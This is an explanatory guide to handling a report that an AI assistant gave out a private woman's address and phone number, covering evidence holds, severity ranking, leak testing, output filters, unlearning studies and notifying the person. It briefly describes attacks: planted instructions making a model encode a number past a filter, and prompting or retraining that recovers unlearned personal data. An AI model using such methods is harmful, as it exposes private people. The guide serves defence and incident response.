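In NIST's guide to incident response, Nelson and colleagues define an incident as an occurrence that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority, or that violates a law or security policy. This is broader than the GDPR's definition of a breach, so staff can open an incident for Owen's letter before deciding whether it describes a breach under the GDPR. Nelson and colleagues also recommend tracking the next steps and the expected time for each, and suggest naming one person to lead the response.

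Their advice is less useful for judging severity. Of the factors they suggest, which include the importance of the affected system, the attacker's progress and how easily the organisation can recover, only "data impact" might cover what could happen to Ruth. They tell organisations to consider privacy and safety risks but give no scale for rating them. The plan from Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) has a similar focus and presents AI incidents mainly as threats to organisations and businesses.

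The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, covers AI systems in more detail in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The framework lists what to log for each answer, including the prompt, the output, the model version, the documents retrieved, the tools called and an identifier that links these records. It also advises keeping the raw output, because the model may never produce it again, and tracking which user inputs enter the training data. Anyone investigating Owen's report would want all of this. But the framework's six sample playbooks (step-by-step instructions for staff) all deal with attacks, such as poisoned training data, and none covers an ordinary request that returns a stranger's address.

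Neither document specifies what an outsider's report should contain. In 2025, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), they also called for legal protection for good-faith researchers and a centre to track known flaws and developers' responses.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and then turned the idea into working software. Most of the existing systems had a set field only for the model's name, but developers said they also needed the version, the product the person used to access the model, and the location. FLARE-AI has six required fields and many optional ones, including a session identifier for finding the logs.

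FLARE-AI's main advantage is that it can send one submission to many developers, agencies and incident databases, which helps if the same trick works on several models. This is a risk when a report contains personal data, because only one company needs Ruth's address. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) reported in July that only a few organisations were receiving reports directly, which limited the risk at that stage. The software scans free text for personal data, but Longpre and colleagues don't describe a similar scan for uploaded files, and Owen's evidence is a screenshot.

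The only content FLARE-AI refuses is child sexual abuse material, which it tells people to report to the authorities. Child safety experts recommended sending the evidence to the proper authority and sending FLARE-AI a separate report without it. The same split would suit personal data. The developer would get the screenshot, and everyone else would learn only that an assistant had given out a private person's address.

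### The first hour

The company's form should ask for details that lead to records or affect the urgency.

| Detail to request | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| Chat link or request identifier | Leads to the stored prompt, context and output |
| Time, time zone, product and model | Narrows the search if there is no identifier |
| Exact prompt, and whether search, memory or connected apps were on | Helps staff repeat the conditions |
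| Screenshot | May be the only surviving copy |
| Any uploaded file or earlier chat that might name the person | May show that the user supplied the data |
| Whether the user has shared the answer or contacted the person | Shows who else has the data |
| Any known danger to the person | Affects how fast staff must act |

A bystander getting unwanted calls will have few of these details. The form should accept a phone number and a screenshot from a caller instead.

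Staff shouldn't ask Owen to run the prompt again. If it worked, it would create another copy of Ruth's details, and the assistant might save them to its memory for his account, which would make later tests harder to interpret. Staff should ask him not to call the number or look Ruth up, and to keep the chat until they confirm they have a copy. He should then delete both the chat and the screenshot.

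At 09:06, software reads the chat link in Owen's form and stops the automatic deletion of that conversation's records. This shouldn't wait for a person. Google keeps some Gemini chats for only 72 hours, so evidence from a Friday evening could be gone by Monday evening. To test for a leak, the company also needs other users' records from the same few minutes. It can preserve these without opening them, but doing so keeps strangers' chats longer than it promised, so the hold should cover only those minutes and have an end date.

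At 09:20, the duty officer moves the screenshot to a restricted store that records who opens it. In the ticket that other staff read, Ruth appears as "Person A", with only the last two digits of her number. Nelson and colleagues advise limiting incident records to authorised staff, but pasting the screenshot into a team chat would undo this. CoSAI suggests using AI to summarise evidence, which would put Ruth's address into another model's context and logs unless someone masks it first.

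At 09:30, Owen gets a reply from a person. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, tells people to expect a response within three days. That is reasonable for routine reports, but somebody should read a report of a disclosed home address within an hour.

### Ranking the report

The company can rate four things separately.

| Factor | Low | Medium | High |
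|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Old office number | Private mobile number | Home address, health or bank details |
| People affected | One or two | Up to a few hundred | Thousands |
| Repeatability | Seen once | Returns occasionally | Returns for most people who ask, or a fault is still active |
| Danger to the person | Minor nuisance | Repeated calls, fraud or embarrassment | Someone could find and hurt them |

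A report's starting priority should be urgent if the danger is high, same day if it is medium, and within three days if it is low. The report moves up one step if at least two of the other factors are high.

| Report | Sensitivity | People | Repeatability | Danger | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New address of a woman hiding from a stalker, seen once | High | Low | Low | High | Urgent |
| Billing details shown to strangers by an active fault | High | High | High | Medium | Urgent |
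| One man's mobile number given out as a helpline for many businesses | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Same day |
| Thousands of old office numbers, returned whenever people ask | Low | High | High | Low | Same day |
| One old office number, seen once | Low | Low | Low | Low | Within three days |

Adding up points would give a worse ranking. If low scored zero, medium one and high two, the woman in hiding and the thousands of old office numbers would both score four, although only her case could end in a death. Longpre and colleagues had a similar problem with a single severity scale in an early version of FLARE-AI. They now rate harm to individuals and harm to society separately.

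Staff usually won't know whether the person is in danger. For a home address, they should assume high danger when deciding how quickly to block it, because a block takes little effort, but they don't need to when deciding how many engineers to assign. If every address took five engineers away from other work, staff would soon start rating addresses lower. By 09:40, the duty officer has marked Owen's report urgent.

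### Testing for a leak first

A leak between users is probably one of the less likely explanations for Owen's letter, but engineers should test for it first because it may still be exposing other people. Suppose one in 100 such reports comes from a real leak, and an active leak exposes 500 people an hour. If the engineers spent two days testing for memorization first, the delay would expose an average of 240 people per report (0.01 × 500 × 48). Testing for a leak first delays the memorization test by only a few hours, and a filter can protect Ruth in the meantime.

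The evidence of a leak also disappears sooner. Server logs expire and users delete chats, whereas the training data should still be there next week. If there was a leak, the company may also have a legal deadline to meet.

At 10:00, the engineers trace Owen's request. By 11:30, they know that the model generated the text for this request and that its input was intact. By 13:00, they have searched other accounts and found no match. Some users have deleted their chats, so the search would have found only about 90% of real leaks. If the starting probability of a leak was 1%, finding no match alone lowers it to about 0.1%. The lead investigator writes down why the company doesn't consider itself aware of a breach.

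The engineers also check the stored context for two other explanations and find no web page, file or memory entry with Ruth's details. On Wednesday, they search the training data and find her name several times, but never with this street or phone number. By Thursday, they have run Owen's prompt 3,000 times on a test copy without the filter, and her details haven't reappeared. The model probably made up the combination, but Ruth could still be a real person at that address.

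### Ways to stop further disclosure

CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, so the staff copy Owen's records before they change anything. The right containment measure depends on where the data came from.

| Measure | When it helps | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a page from retrieval | The assistant found the data online | Fast | Copies of the page may remain |
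| Delete a memory entry | The data came from the user's account | Fast | The assistant may find it again in old chats, files or email |
| Filter the output | Staff know the exact details to block | Fast | Misses other spellings and products without the filter |
| Disable a feature | A leak or faulty tool is still active | Fast | All users lose the feature |
| Unlearning | The model memorized the data | Slow | People may still recover the data, and the model may get worse at other tasks |

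For assistants with memory, CoSAI suggests purging the conversation history. This is safe only after staff have copied it. CoSAI also suggests lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. But if the model has memorized a person's real number and that number is its most likely answer, lowering the temperature will make it appear more often.

Disabling a feature affects everyone, so the company should decide in advance who can order it. In CoSAI's example, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, the engineers carry it out, and the lawyers advise.

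At 09:45 on Tuesday, before anyone knows the source, the staff block Ruth's phone number and any answer that contains both her full name and her street. They don't block her name alone, because that would affect everybody called Ruth Calloway. The filter can store a hash of the number, which is a code computed from the digits, instead of a readable copy, and compare it with the hash of each phone number in an answer. Possible phone numbers are few enough that a thief could hash them all and look for a match, so the calculation should include a secret key.

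CoSAI recommends filtering output but gives no figures on how well it works. Filters probably work better against accidents than against attackers, because an attacker can make a model encode a number, as in Fairoze and colleagues' experiments with planted instructions. The staff should test Ruth's filter in every product, including the API, which OpenAI's name filter didn't cover. They should also test it in several languages, and with the digits spaced out or written as words.

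Nelson and colleagues distinguish emergency measures that staff must remove within hours, temporary ones that last up to two weeks, and permanent ones. Ruth's filter starts as a temporary measure with a review after two weeks. Without such reviews, a company could accumulate many blocked details that nobody can explain.

### How well unlearning works

Unlearning means training a finished model further so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, tested 19 methods on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, after training it on the Enron emails. They tried to recover people's contact details in three ways: asking directly, adding examples to the prompt, and training the model again on 50 examples. These are some of their results, from tests in which the methods received 20% of the personal data to unlearn:

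| Model | Recovered by direct questions | With examples in the prompt | After retraining on 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% |
| Gradient ascent, which makes the details less likely | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| DPO, which trains the model to prefer another answer | 0.0% | 30.6% | 66.0% |
| RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% |
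| Trained without the emails | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% |

The baseline in the last row is the model trained without the emails. It still gave 13.1% of the details after the 50 examples, perhaps because it had learned how Enron built its email addresses. Good guesses could therefore explain some of the other recoveries, but not a rate of 54.3%.

Retraining requires the model's weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune it. Owen has neither, so the first two columns matter more for ordinary users of a closed assistant like him, and gradient ascent did well in those columns. A company shouldn't test only with direct questions, because they suggested that DPO had removed everything when a few examples in the prompt still recovered as much as before unlearning. Training the model on randomly reassigned answers raised recovery by direct questions to 40.7%.

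RMU resisted all three attacks best, but the model's score on questions about news articles fell from 27.4 to 8.4. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026), an experiment on a newer Gemma model that can also read images, found a similar trade-off. With IDK, the most resistant method, only 8.8% of attacks succeeded, but the model's average score for general ability dropped to 35.1. In Chen and colleagues' tests, however, direct recovery was slightly higher after training the model to answer "I don't know". A company therefore needs to test the methods on its own model rather than rely on published rankings.

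Ordinary conversation can also bring unlearned material back. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, used gradient ascent and a related method to make a Llama model unlearn hazardous biology. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell to about 25%, the same as guessing. Only asking it to reconsider its answers raised accuracy to between 41% and 53%, depending on the variant. The effect may be smaller for phone numbers, which the model must write out in full. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites other work in which rephrasing or translating a question recovered unlearned information.

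Chen and colleagues also found that unlearning some people's details suppressed other people's details nearly as much. The methods are therefore imprecise, though this side effect is welcome if all the details are private. The smallest set they tried to unlearn was 5% of the personal data, so their results provide little evidence about removing one woman's address.

Unlearning is therefore a poor emergency measure. If the engineers had found that the model had memorized Ruth's details, the better plan would be to filter them now and remove them from the training data for the next model. The model that Chen and colleagues trained without the emails leaked little and kept nearly all its general ability.

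### What to tell people at each stage

The company should tell people what it has checked, and update them when it learns more.

| What the company knows | Reporter | Person in the answer | Business customers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has only the report | It has saved the records and is checking for a leak | Nothing yet, unless there is an immediate danger | Nothing yet | Nothing yet, unless many people report the same thing |
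| The data may be real, but the source is unknown | Which sources it has ruled out | A warning, if they may be in danger or could act on it | A warning, if their product may also disclose the data | A short notice, if many people may be affected |
| A leak is confirmed | That it was a leak, and how to delete the data | What was disclosed, when, to how many people, and what they can do | Immediate notice with the affected requests | A notice, then the cause and the number of people affected |
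| The checks found no leak | What it searched and what it couldn't search | The source and how to get the data removed, if the details are real | The result, if they had received a warning | The result, if the claim had become public |

At 13:30 on Tuesday, the staff write to Owen: "We found no sign that these details came from another user. Our search could not cover deleted conversations." They don't tell him yet that the model invented the text, because they haven't searched the training data.

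They also shouldn't tell Owen whether Ruth is real or lives at that address, even if they find out. An abusive former partner could fake a screenshot and use the company's answer to confirm where she lives. Nothing suggests Owen is doing this, but staff can't judge a reporter's motives from a polite email, so the rule should apply to everyone.

### Finding Ruth without collecting more data

The company has a name, an address and a phone number, but it doesn't know whether they belong together. If the model invented the number, calling it and asking for Ruth would give her name to another stranger. Searching the company's own accounts could turn up several people called Ruth Calloway, and staff would have to look through their details to choose between them. Buying a profile from a data broker would probably show whether the details match, but the company would then know much more about Ruth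 than the assistant had disclosed.

Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that doesn't otherwise need to identify someone doesn't have to collect extra data to identify them just to comply with the GDPR. The company still has to decide whether it should try to warn a woman who may be in danger.

It makes sense to begin with the check that reveals the least. On Friday, the staff look up the address in a postal database, which confirms that the building exists without showing who lives there. One authorised person then checks a public register for Ruth's name and records only "found" or "not found". The result, "not found", is weak evidence that she doesn't live there, because people hiding from someone often keep their names off such registers.

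The staff write to "The occupier" and leave out Ruth's name, because somebody else may open the letter. They explain that an AI assistant may have displayed the address together with a person's name, and give a reference number. The letter could easily look like a scam, so they ask the reader to find the contact details on the company's website. If Ruth calls, the staff ask which name she is concerned about and don't read hers out.

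Sending a letter for every invented address would needlessly alarm many people. The company should send letters only when an answer links a full name to a real home address and staff can't rule out danger.

### Closing the report as unresolved

A month later, nobody has replied to the letter. The model probably invented the details, but the training data may contain a version that the search missed, and a leak remains barely possible. The company can close the report as unresolved if:

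- staff have read every relevant record that still existed and listed those that had expired
- they have finished the leak test and estimated how many real leaks it would have found
- the filter works in every product and has an owner and a review date
- they have tried to warn anyone who might be in danger, or have recorded why they couldn't
- a colleague who didn't work on the case agrees that no quick check remains

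A failed attempt to reproduce the answer isn't enough to close a report, and neither is a reporter who stops replying.

The company should reopen the report if Ruth's number or address appears in another one, if the occupier replies, or if engineers find a fault that was active that Tuesday morning. It can recognise a second report from the keyed hashes, so it doesn't need to keep the screenshot. Unless the law requires otherwise, the staff delete the screenshot and the strangers' chats they preserved, and keep a closing note without Ruth's details. They tell Owen that they couldn't establish the source, and give him a reference number to use if it happens again.
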